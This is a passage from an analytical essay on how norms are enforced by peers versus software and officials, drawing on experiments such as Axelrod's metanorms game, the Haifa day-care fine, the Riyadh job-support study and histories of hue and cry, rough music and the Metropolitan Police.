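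The opposing view is that patchy enforcement spares some people more than others. An officer can let a friend off and fine a stranger, and people with private space and good lawyers can break rules more safely than people without them. A camera photographs whoever runs the light, although somebody still decides which junctions get cameras. Disobedience can also serve bad causes, as resistance to civil rights law in the American South did. On this view, people who dislike a rule should change it openly, through elections and courts. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, a poll produced more changes than rewarding people who broke with the norm. This modestly supports the view, though with six groups per condition the difference could be chance, and a poll requires somebody willing to hold it.

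Both sides have a better case against some technologies than others. *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011) discusses designs that make breaking a law difficult or impossible. An early example is Apple's power to remove apps from people's iPhones, which it used against sexually suggestive apps in 2010. If nobody can break a law, there is no defendant, no court case and no breach for onlookers to copy. Making a breach impossible may be fine for a car that brakes before a collision, but it is a poor way to enforce a rule whose merits people dispute.

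A driver caught by a camera has still made a choice, and can contest the fine or complain to a newspaper. Reliable punishment leaves the protest visible but increases the penalty a protester can expect. In the formula above, doubling the penalty raises a tipping threshold from 30% to 40%. Every group changed when the threshold was 30%, but most got stuck when it was 40%.

### When only the owner sees the violations

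Many platforms combine features of both. A user can write a forbidden post, but software removes it before others read it, and the company keeps a record. The company can then count these attempts, but users see about as little dissent as they would if breaking the rule were impossible, unless they find coded language that gets past the filter.

An owner could use this knowledge well, by noticing that a rule had become unpopular and dropping it early, so that no one had to face the consequences of being the first to break it. But it could also use the same records to find the ten people in the earlier example who would break the rule regardless, and ban them before anyone followed.

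Even a well-meaning owner could mistake a low count of violators for a sign that users support the rule. With half of the violations hidden, the owner would count 19 violators among 100 users, but the other 81 would also have broken the rule if they had seen every violation. Because the filter itself keeps the count low, an owner that wants to know whether users still support a rule has to ask them.

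Publishing the true count would restart the cascade in this example, because 19 known violators are enough to bring in ten more. In a group where few people were willing to go first, a low count might discourage them, as instant feedback did in the colour experiment. On present evidence, publishing what users say they want is safer, and it doesn't require anyone to break the rule.

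## Why people also enforce norms that harm them

A filter that hides violations can leave users unaware of how many others dislike a rule. This also happens without software, and people then punish each other for breaking a rule that few of them want. Punishment alone can sustain a rule even if everyone knows it is useless. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) explains how, and its result is a serious problem for the claim that human enforcement keeps norms tied to human interests.

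### Punishing people who don't punish

In Boyd and Richerson's model, people can punish one another at some loss to themselves, and strategies that earn more become more common. Some people, whom they call moralistic, follow the rule and punish anyone who breaks it or who fails to punish a breach. If the punishment is severe enough, a population of moralists is stable whatever the rule requires, because nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently.

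Suppose, for example, that 20 villagers hold a weekly ceremony that does nobody any good, and each loses 10 by attending. If someone stays at home, each of the other 19 gives up 1 to make that person lose 2. Someone who stays at home therefore saves 10 but loses 38. A villager who attends but doesn't punish an absentee saves 1 but loses 36, because 18 others punish the leniency. Everyone would be better off without the ceremony, yet each villager does best by attending and punishing. Neither calculation depends on the ceremony's value to the village, so the ceremony could survive even if it did some harm.

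People might escape a harmful norm by leaving. *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (Fowler, 2005) modelled a population in which people could also stay out of the joint project. Punishers came to dominate, but the results suggested that punishment could enforce only behaviour that improved people's payoffs. In the village, anyone who could drop out unpunished for less than 10 would do so. The harm a norm can do therefore depends partly on how easily people can get away from those who enforce it, which is harder in a family or a village than in a queue.

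It is also unclear why anyone would punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, and people who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others also benefit. Punishing these free riders solves the problem only if people do it.

### Axelrod's two games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this in 1986 with 20 agents, each of which had a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness between 0 and 1. His norms game works as follows:

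1. Each agent in turn gets a chance to break the norm, and learns the probability *S* that any given other agent would see it.
2. The agent breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than *S*.
3. Each agent that sees the breach punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.
4. After four rounds, the agents with the highest payoffs leave two copies of themselves and those with the lowest leave none. Small random mutations also occur.

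In the metanorms game, agents can also punish anyone they see letting a violation go unpunished, and they are as vengeful towards these lenient agents as towards violators.

| Event | Payoff to the agent acting | Payoff to others |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the norm | +3 | −1 to every other agent |
| Punishing a violator | −2 | −9 to the violator |
| Punishing a lenient agent (metanorms game only) | −2 | −9 to the lenient agent |

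Axelrod ran each game five times for 100 generations. The norms game gave mixed results, and he concluded that the norm would usually collapse because punishing lowered the punisher's own score. In the metanorms game, the norm became established all five times.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran each game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm collapses in the norms game. In the metanorms game, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

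The norm collapsed because agents broke it too rarely to keep punishment worthwhile. When everyone punishes, boldness settles at 4/169, or about 0.024, so agents break the norm only when others are very unlikely to see. An agent that ignores such a breach is also unlikely to be seen. With Axelrod's payoffs, punishing stops being worthwhile once boldness falls below about 0.014, and random changes can push the group below that level. Agents then become more lenient, which makes boldness advantageous again. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for breaking the norm from 3 to 10, it lasted in almost every run, because more frequent breaches gave agents more opportunities to punish leniency.

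They also tried making the punishment of lenient agents ten times milder, and the norm collapsed quickly. They consider this version more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who arrives late, but they rarely grumble at others for not complaining about it, and surely less fiercely when they do.

These results suggest that Boyd and Richerson's trap is fragile, but they don't show that it sustains only useful norms. If a breach in the metanorms game hurts nobody, the −1 becomes 0 and, by the same algebra, boldness is 3/169, or about 0.018. That is still high enough for punishing to be worthwhile, so the agents could keep up a ban on something harmless, though with less margin. If each breach gave every other agent +1, boldness would settle at about 0.012 and the ban should collapse.

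### Whom people punish in experiments

Real people sometimes punish leniency. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) had pairs of people in the United Kingdom and India play a prisoner's dilemma in front of one or more onlookers, who could pay to punish the players. In some versions, the onlookers could then pay to punish each other (higher-order punishment). The encounters were anonymous and happened only once, so nobody could gain a reputation or had reason to fear later revenge.

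Each British onlooker was less likely to punish a player who had exploited a cooperator when other onlookers were present, and punished less severely, but the combined penalty was larger. When onlookers could punish each other, they severely punished those who failed to punish the exploiter and those who punished without justification. With these penalties in place, a player who expected the other to cooperate did best by cooperating too. Indian onlookers punished less overall. They noticeably punished each other only for failing to punish an exploiter, and exploiting a cooperator was still profitable.

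The British results are a partial answer to Boyd and Richerson, because higher-order punishment there also restrained people who abused the power to punish. In India, letting onlookers punish each other had no discernible effect on how they treated the players. But the norm in this experiment was cooperation, which is useful, and people don't have to be trapped into defending it. The results therefore can't show whether people would do the same for a pointless ceremony.

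People also tend to punish more harshly when others do. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?*, tested this with 501 Americans who played a prisoner's dilemma online. Participants could spend up to ten points on punishing a partner who defected, and each point spent took three from the partner. They said how much they would spend at each level of punishment that a group of earlier players might have chosen. The earlier players' choices did not affect the participants' earnings. On average, participants punished more when the earlier players had punished more, which Li and colleagues call "conformist punishment". In a companion experiment with 498 people, the share of earlier players who had cooperated had a smaller effect on punishment.

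In the study's simulations, conformist punishment helped cooperation get started. It could presumably also help a bad rule get started if a few early enforcers were harsh, but the experiment didn't test that because participants could punish only defectors. Asking people to respond to every possible level of punishment by others may also have made them adjust their own punishment more than they would in ordinary life. And 46% of participants never punished.

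Some people punish cooperators when experimenters allow it. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 participant pools around the world. In each round, four players each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so each contribution was a gain for the group but a loss for the contributor. Players then saw what the others had given and could pay one token to deduct three from another player.

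In every pool, players punished people who had given less than they had themselves. In some pools they also often punished people who had given as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. Over ten rounds with punishment, contributions averaged 18 tokens in Boston and under 6 in Athens. Some of the antisocial punishment was probably revenge by low contributors on people they suspected of punishing them. The punishers may not have thought that anyone *ought* to contribute less, so this isn't quite the same as enforcing a harmful norm. But it does show that when every member of a group can punish, punishment can discourage behaviour that would help the group. A program that fined only low contributors would probably have worked better in Athens than the players' own punishment.

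### Norms that most people privately reject

In the village example, everyone knows that the ceremony is useless. Often, though, people who reject a norm don't know that others reject it too. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. On Bicchieri's account, they may well go on conforming, because what they do depends on what they think others do and expect.

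Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands a large say in whether their wives took jobs. The men attended sessions of about 30 men from the same area. Asked privately, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But on average they guessed that only 63% of the others in the room would agree, and about three quarters guessed too low.

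The researchers then told a random half of the men the true level of support in their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the level of support, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who were not.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. In the informed group, 16% of wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. There was no clear difference in how many had such a job. One accurate figure about their neighbours led some men to act on an opinion they already held, though the study was too short to show whether the local norm changed, and the results relied on the husbands' reports.

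Such mistakes can begin when people who expect disapproval keep quiet. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) found that people may go further and punish others for expressing views they privately share. One experiment pressured participants at a wine tasting to agree with ratings that contradicted their own judgement, and another put similar pressure on participants evaluating an academic text. Those who gave in then publicly criticised the lone dissenter, though they judged that person less harshly in private.

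Willer and colleagues explain this as an attempt to look sincere. Attacking a dissenter seems more sincere than merely agreeing with the group, which people might do just to fit in. Their third experiment suggested that the tactic works, since observers took enforcement as a sign of real support. That gives everyone else one more reason to think the norm is popular. Wine ratings matter little to most people, so the experiments can't establish how often this happens with norms about work, marriage or religion. But they do undermine the assumption that people enforce a rule because they want it, and much of the supposed link between human enforcement and human interests depends on that assumption.

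### How long a ruinous norm can last

Kulveit and colleagues accept that some cultural practices spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion, but they argue that such practices could do only limited damage. A norm that badly weakened its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, and even a fully anti-human ideology needed enough living humans to keep it going. They call this protection imperfect and worry that AI systems able to spread an ideology without human followers would remove it.

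The protection is slow, because it works through the failure of whole groups. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) studied how often groups fail, using reports on New Guinea, where small societies frequently fought each other. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region. They estimated that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

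A rough calculation gives a similar result for eliminating a harmful norm. If groups with a ruinous norm disappear at the New Guinea rates, nobody else adopts the norm, and a generation lasts 25 years, the number of such groups would halve in about 46 years at the highest rate and nearly 1,100 at the lowest. Imitating a more successful neighbour is faster, but people must notice the difference and be free to change.

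The protection is also weak, because a norm can make its followers miserable without making their community fail. Footbinding crippled Chinese women for centuries in a society that remained large and powerful. It ended mainly because reformers campaigned against it and families pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Kulveit and colleagues describe a limit on catastrophe, which offers little help to someone living under an ordinary bad norm. That person has to rely on other people changing their minds and behaviour.

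Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that speeds up the process but none that slows it down, and for treating people as onlookers. Jedlička expects people to organise and resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did more recently when they went on strike over AI and demanded protective rules. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

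Jedlička doesn't discuss peer sanctions, but the criticism applies to them. If people object to losing the power to judge one another, they may fight to keep it long before any community collapses. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. People who resist also need to know that others share their grievance. Most of the men in Riyadh already agreed with each other but had not acted on it.

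Human enforcement therefore allows harmful norms to be corrected but does not make correction likely. The men in Riyadh could act as soon as they learned what their neighbours thought, because much of what had held them back was the disapproval they expected from each other. If an automated system had penalised them, the same news would have corrected their beliefs about their neighbours, but the penalty would have stayed in force until the system's operator removed it.

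## What a costly punishment tells other people

People who don't know their neighbours' opinions, like the men in Riyadh, have to infer them from what the neighbours do. A public rebuke may deter the offender, and it also gives onlookers evidence about how the group regards the rule and what sort of person the rebuker is. According to the third part of the claim about human enforcement, norms depend on this evidence. Software seems especially likely to remove that evidence, because a program gives up nothing when it punishes someone.

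### Why the cost matters

Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage* gives the example of Dan, who criticises Ted for going on Facebook at work. Their colleague Charlotte may conclude that Dan won't slack off if he joins her on an important project. But Dan could be a slacker who criticises others to look good. Charlotte can discount this only if slackers usually find criticising others more trouble than it's worth.

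Let *B* be what Dan gains if Charlotte trusts him, and *C* what criticising Ted costs him, after subtracting any thanks he gets for it. Criticism reliably marks Dan as trustworthy when:

C (for a trustworthy person) < B < C (for an untrustworthy person)

If both kinds of people lost less than *B* by speaking up, everyone would do it and Charlotte would learn nothing. If both lost more than *B*, nobody would speak up.

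*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why trustworthy people might lose less by punishing others. The victims and bosses who reward honesty also tend to reward people who deter selfishness. And trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from revenge.

In practice, some slackers find punishing less burdensome than some trustworthy people do, so Jordan and colleagues' model uses probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Charlotte's colleagues are trustworthy. She gains 10 by working with a trustworthy one and loses 20 by working with a slacker, so choosing at random loses her 5 on average. On any given occasion, 60% of trustworthy people and 10% of slackers find punishing easy enough to be worthwhile. A colleague who punishes therefore has an 86% chance of being trustworthy,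 and working with that person gains Charlotte about 6 on average. A colleague who stays silent has only a 31% chance of being trustworthy.

If office software reprimands Ted automatically, it may deter him just as well. But then Dan has done nothing that Charlotte can judge him by, so she is back to even odds and, with these payoffs, does best to work with nobody.

### Punishing, helping and being seen

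Jordan and colleagues tested the idea on 1,199 pairs of people online. One member of each pair, the signaller, first played a game with strangers. In the simplest version, the signaller watched someone decide whether to share money with another player, and could pay to punish that person for keeping it all. The other member, the chooser, then decided how much money to entrust to the signaller, depending on whether the signaller had punished. The experimenters tripled the money, and the signaller decided how much to give back.

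Choosers sent punishers 62% of their money on average and non-punishers 45%. Choosers were right to trust punishers more, since punishers returned 45% of the tripled money and non-punishers 37%. Choosers therefore got back about $1.36 for each dollar they sent to a punisher, compared with $1.11 for each dollar they sent to a non-punisher.

In other versions, signallers had a chance to share their own money with a stranger, either instead of punishing or as well.

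| | Could only punish | Could do both | Could only help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra trust in punishers (percentage points) | 16 | 4 | – |
| Extra money returned by punishers (percentage points) | 8 | No clear difference | – |
| Signallers who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra trust in helpers (percentage points) | – | 37 | 39 |
| Extra money returned by helpers (percentage points) | – | 22 | 25 |

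Punishing was a useful sign of trustworthiness mainly when people deciding whom to trust had no better evidence. Similarly, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation* that onlookers who compensated a victim earned a better reputation than those who punished the offender, but only if the onlookers had been free to choose between the two.

These results weaken the case against automation. If software takes over punishment, people can still show that they are trustworthy by helping someone, which works better than punishing. But helping a stranger doesn't necessarily show that the helper expects the same of others. Bicchieri's conditional followers need to know what others expect, and a rebuke is clearer evidence of that than help is.

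People also punish when nobody can identify them, which is hard to explain by reputation alone. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, suggest that people act out of habit as though others were watching, because others usually are. In anonymous, one-off experiments with 6,076 participants, people punished selfishness more when they hadn't had a chance to share money themselves. Outrage followed the same pattern in experiments with another 8,440 people. A person's anger can therefore be sincere even if a habit of protecting their reputation affects its strength.

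Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, simulated the punishment game with agents built on a language model. In public, 64.8% of the agents punished, compared with 48.9% in private. The researchers had added components to the agents until the simulation reproduced the human results from 2016, so these figures are a prediction about people that still needs testing.

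### What people infer from a law

Legal scholars use the term "expressive function" for the idea that laws and penalties show what a society condemns as well as deterring it. This is hard to test because legislators often ban things that people already disapprove of. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by studying legal thresholds. Selling alcohol to someone aged 17 years and 11 months does about as much harm as selling it to someone two months older. If people judge the two sales very differently, the law is probably the reason.

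Their experiments involved 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Participants read short stories about people on either side of a threshold, and most could win a bonus by correctly guessing how others would judge the behaviour. In the British samples that Lane and colleagues reported in a 2021 working paper, the illegal alcohol sale scored between 0.86 and 1.10 lower than the legal one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The age of consent and the limit on undeclared cash at customs had similar effects. The drop was smaller for drink-driving (0.38 to 0.61) and speeding (0.27 to 0.78). Thresholds with no legal meaning produced no such drop. Goerges, Lane and colleagues later confirmed that law influences norms in a study of about 4,000 people, and found little difference by gender or race.

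Lane and colleagues attribute the drop to what people infer about the shopkeeper. Selling to the younger customer risks a penalty for the same small profit, so a shopkeeper who does it seems to care less about others. Participants inferred this from the rule and the shopkeeper's choice, without watching anyone punish the shopkeeper. People can therefore learn what a society condemns even if a machine carries out the penalties.

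In Lane and colleagues' model, the message is weaker when people break the law by accident or the authorities can't measure breaches accurately. This may be why speeding had less effect. By the same reasoning, users who know that a filter often makes mistakes will learn little about someone from the deletion of that person's post.

People may also draw conclusions from an authority's choice of penalty. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) models a policymaker who knows something the public doesn't, such as how many people cheat on their taxes. A harsh penalty can reveal that cheating is common, which makes it less shameful. A policymaker who wants people to believe that most others behave well should therefore choose a milder penalty. But if people underestimate how much harm an act does, a harsher penalty can persuade them to take it seriously.

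Bénabou and Tirole find that policymakers have reason to adjust penalties to send a message only when penalties are costly to impose. If punishing costs nothing, they can set whatever penalty produces the level of compliance they want. A company with cheap enforcement software is close to that position, so it has less need to appeal to its users' sense of what is right.

Who chooses a penalty may matter more than who carries it out. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006) in which players could contribute to a shared project and faced a penalty too small to deter selfishness. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the players voted for it, largely because the votes led players to expect more from each other. Software enforcing a rule that its users had voted for might keep much of this effect, though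 the experiment didn't involve software.

### The day-care fine

A penalty can also teach people that a breach is less serious than they thought. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. Parents paid the fine to the owner with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and the teacher received none of the money. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

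The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published figures.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The usual explanation, which the paper's title suggests, is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and once lateness had a price they felt entitled to buy it. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. That would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents wouldn't forget what they had learned.

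*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres with the same fine. Lateness rose again, and rose a little further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had already been late more often. In online surveys that describe the same situation, however, people say they would be late less often under a fine, and return to their earlier answers when it ends. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but the conflict is a good reason not to assume the Haifa result applies generally.

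The opposite happened with real parents in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a fine. Parents had helped design the fine, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. Any of these features could account for the difference from Haifa. Lateness was also rare in Asnières to begin with, at roughly 0.6% of pick-ups.

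In both places, staff already saw every late parent, so better detection would have added little. A company that automates penalties should worry more about what users infer from its published list of penalties. If the list shows that a user's tenth insult brings no heavier penalty than the first, some users will decide they can keep insulting people and accept the penalty each time.

### What newcomers learn from silly rules

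A newcomer has to work out whether a group will enforce its rules. Serious breaches such as theft may be too rare to provide much evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that trivial rules help provide more. They call a rule "silly" if following it makes no direct difference to anyone's welfare, as with many dress codes and forms of greeting. People break these rules often, so a newcomer gets many chances to see how others react.

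In an invented example, a newcomer thinks a group is equally likely to be strict, with members punishing 90% of breaches, or lax, with members punishing 30%. After seeing members punish one breach, the newcomer should put the chance that the group is strict at 75%, and after three in a row at 96%. Seeing three breaches takes three years if the only breaches are yearly thefts, but three weeks if somebody also breaks the dress code every week. The newcomer would recognize a lax group quickly too, because the estimate falls from 50% to about 13% if the first breach goes unpunished.

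Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that groups with more silly rules do better in their model if the rules are no burden to follow. Real silly rules usually are a burden, as in the earlier example of villagers trapped in a pointless weekly ceremony. The argument also assumes that people who enforce the dress code would act against a thief.

Silly rules may also help enforcers learn. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to forage for berries by trial and error. One kind was poisonous, but its effects came too late for agents to connect them easily with eating it. Agents did better when eating it was taboo and others punished them for it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made the agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, because it gave them more practice. The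 experimenters rewarded the agents for punishing correctly, so this doesn't explain why people would take the trouble to punish.

If software enforces a forum's trivial rules, its members lose some of this practice. A newcomer who sees a filter delete every swear word learns that the filter works, but can't tell whether anyone would step in if one member threatened another. That loss matters on a forum that relies on its members to deal with threats. If software handles threats too, the newcomer mainly needs to know how reliable it is.

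### Feuds and shows of outrage

Punishing someone is informative because it burdens the punisher, and that burden often includes a risk of revenge. Some low contributors apparently took revenge in the experiments by Herrmann and colleagues. Enforcement between neighbours can also turn violent, as it did when two people in Shasta County shot stray cattle. If a program imposes the penalty, the offender has no neighbour to take revenge on. But because no neighbour takes that risk, the penalty would also reveal less about the neighbours, so a community can't remove the danger and keep all of the information.

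The risk is also greater for some people than for others. Gordon, Madden and Lea (2014) found in *Both Loved and Feared* that people thought well of those who punished wrongdoers but believed that only a dominant person could intervene successfully. Someone of low status may therefore be unable to earn trust by punishing, however honest they are. Automatic enforcement could be a clear improvement for that person.

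Another objection is that rewarding people for punishing encourages them to do it for show. Someone who points out a neighbour eating secretly during a fast also advertises their own piety. On social media, likes can add to the reward. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of moral behaviour online, argues that third-party punishment works only when people have to cooperate with the same group. Strangers who join in condemning someone online may never deal with that person again, so they can gain reputation without doing much to improve anyone's conduct.

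*How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (Jordan and Kteily, 2023) reports four studies, with 10,343 Americans, that tested how far an audience encourages hasty punishment. Some participants decided whether to sign a real petition, such as one calling for a university to fire a professor over racist comments, and could first read articles presenting the opposing view. Other participants from the same political party then divided 50 cents with them.

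These evaluators gave signers about 8 cents more than non-signers. Strong partisans gave signers 10 or 11 cents more, and weak partisans about 6. Signing a petition takes very little effort, so by the logic of costly signals it should have revealed less about the signers, but the evaluators seem to have rewarded the condemnation anyway.

People signed more often when they knew that evaluators would see their decision, and some of the extra signers hadn't considered the other side. On average, evaluators rated people who signed after spending little time on opposing views as more loyal to the cause but less fair and less competent, and gave them less money. When participants knew that evaluators would also see whether they had considered the other side, more of them did so. A platform could therefore discourage some careless outrage by changing what the audience sees, while still leaving punishment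 to people.

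## How enforcement moved from neighbours to officials

For most of history, ordinary people did much of the work that police and prosecutors do now. Governments gradually took over that work, which provides an earlier test of the claim that norms depend on ordinary people to enforce them.

### Complaints in a foragers' camp

In the early 1970s the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari still lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and no adult could give another orders. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) analysed notes on 308 of their conversations from 1974 and 1996–97. People criticised somebody's conduct in 171 of these conversations and gave praise in only 22. Open complaints made up 76% of the criticism and mockery, mime and jokes 22%, and only four cases included violence.

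People criticised by one person showed no visible response in 27 of 43 cases, compared with 39 of 128 when a group criticised them. But everyone present joined in only 43 times, and some people held back so that the offender would have enough support to stay in the camp. Wiessner never saw anyone punished for not joining in, which counts against Boyd and Richerson's explanation of why people punish, at least among the Ju/'hoansi.

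Of 124 cases of group punishment, 18 led to visible reform or a promise of it, and 11 had bad consequences for the punishers, such as tension in the camp or a broken relationship. These figures are rough because one offence could produce several conversations and Wiessner chose the recording times to suit other fieldwork.

Men received most of the criticism, but communities punished women severely for relationships with outsiders. In 1974 a group drove out a woman after she had several relationships with Bantu men from neighbouring peoples, and she later died. In the 1990s a village shunned a family because the wife drank and slept with Bantu men. The villagers refused to share with the family and asked Wiessner not to give them anything either. After the wife died, they welcomed her husband and children back. A leading hunter believed to have committed incest also went into exile, but relatives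 kept visiting him, and by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again.

### Pursuit, mockery and outlawry

Medieval English law made neighbours responsible for catching criminals. Anyone who discovered a serious crime had to raise the "hue and cry", a shout for help that obliged others to join the chase. Under the Statute of Winchester of 1285, a district had to pay for a robbery if its residents failed to produce the robbers. The same law required watchmen to hold any stranger who passed at night until morning.

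Villagers also enforced norms that no court had asked them to enforce. In "rough music", a crowd banged pots and pans outside someone's house, sometimes for several nights, and might parade an effigy. The targets included adulterers, wives who scolded or beat their husbands, and husbands who put up with it. The historian E. P. Thompson found that nineteenth-century crowds increasingly turned on men who beat their wives. The crowds had changed whom they punished without needing anyone's permission, as the claim about human enforcement predicts, but for generations the same custom had helped keep wives obedient.

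Iceland had courts and laws from about 930 to 1262, but no king or police. Victims or their relatives brought cases themselves and, if they won, had to carry out the judgment. The heaviest sentence was full outlawry, which made it illegal to feed or shelter the outlaw and allowed anyone to kill him without penalty. People with powerful friends could enforce a judgment much more easily. According to *Eyrbyggja saga*, leading men barred women from bringing cases over killings after the female heirs of a dead chieftain had handled one badly.

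### Law as a guide for ordinary punishers

In *Law without the State*, Hadfield and Weingast (2022) argue that law does not require a central authority that can force people to obey, though most social scientists define it that way. They point out that medieval Iceland, merchant guilds and the mining camps of Gold Rush California all had legal order without one. People in these communities punished wrongdoers themselves, often by refusing to deal with them, and the law helped them do it together.

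Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merchant with two customers gains 30 by selling bad cloth and loses 20 for each customer who leaves. The merchant will be deterred only if both would leave. But the customers may disagree about how bad the cloth has to be before they should leave, and neither wants the trouble of finding another merchant if the other will keep buying. A guild that publicly declares which cloth is unacceptable solves this problem, even if it has no officers, because each customer then knows when to expect the other to leave.

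Hadfield and Weingast argue that this need for coordination explains why laws tend to be general, public and stable. People will help enforce the rules only if they can predict how the rules classify a case and expect the rules to protect them too. Lawmakers who rely on volunteers therefore have to keep the rules acceptable to those volunteers, much as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model.

### Police and prosecutors

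In eighteenth-century England, victims of crime usually had to prosecute at their own expense. Many gave up or accepted money to drop the case. The government offered rewards for convictions, which encouraged corruption. Jonathan Wild was the most famous of the "thief-takers" who lived on this money. He organised thefts, returned the goods for a fee and sent uncooperative thieves to the gallows. He was hanged in 1725.

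In 1829 Parliament created the Metropolitan Police, a full-time uniformed force for London. Robert Peel, the minister responsible, argued that crime was rising and that the patchwork of parish constables and watchmen couldn't control it. Many people feared that the police would spy on them for the government. A parliamentary committee that Peel chaired had concluded in 1822 that effective policing was hard to reconcile with English liberty.

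Police officers gradually took over most prosecutions as well. England appointed a Director of Public Prosecutions in 1879 but had no national prosecution service independent of the police until 1986. Public prosecution and written procedure were meant to make the outcome depend less on a victim's money or a suspect's popularity. They also gave defendants a record of the case to use in an appeal.

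None of this gives a clean comparison of before and after. Some London parishes had paid watchmen long before 1829, and in some cases officials stepped in because peer sanctions were already failing. According to Wiessner, homicides among the Ju/'hoansi rose enormously between 1993 and 2003 as alcohol spread and people settled in permanent villages. Punishing offenders had become too risky, so many went unpunished, and government-backed councils of traditional leaders began to take over enforcement.

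### Christie's objection

The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie argued in "Conflicts as Property" (1977) that professionals steal conflicts from the people involved. He returned to the argument in "Participatory justice", a chapter of *Limits to Pain*. In his view, a crime victim loses once to the offender and again to the state, which takes over the case and leaves the victim with almost no part in it.

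Christie thinks the biggest loss is the chance to clarify norms by asking, "How wrong was the thief, how right was the victim?" People might want to discuss whether it matters that the thief was poor and the house-owner rich, or that the thief's wife had just left. Lawyers learn to treat most of this as irrelevant. Neighbours could have worked out how serious the offence was by arguing about it, but a court shows how seriously society takes it through the length of the sentence.

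One objection is that a strong victim could bully a weak offender, or the reverse, and that families might start feuds. Christie replies that many crimes are between equals and that the discussion would be public. He wants conciliators who have no power, don't become experts and have to live among the people they deal with. He also accepts that some cases would still need the state.

The reply is less convincing for people whom the whole neighbourhood dislikes. The Ju/'hoansi woman who was involved with outsiders was expelled after a long discussion of her conduct. Restorative justice, in which victims and offenders meet to agree on how to repair the harm, owes much to Christie's idea. Yet Wood and Suzuki (2020) argue in *Are conflicts property?* that such meetings in most English-speaking countries have many of the faults Christie found in courts.

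### What officials left to ordinary people

Police still needed victims and witnesses to report most crimes, just as the French authorities had needed people to report duels. A victim who thought the likely penalty too harsh could keep quiet.

Juries could also refuse to apply a harsh law. Under an act of 1713, stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house was punishable by death, and English juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". When Parliament raised the limit to £5 in 1827, some juries started valuing goods at £4 19s. In 1830 bankers petitioned Parliament to stop hanging forgers, because they thought milder penalties would make convictions easier to get. By the end of the decade Parliament had abolished the death penalty for forgery and most thefts. Jurors were one source of pressure among several, and their refusals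 helped reformers show that the law didn't work.

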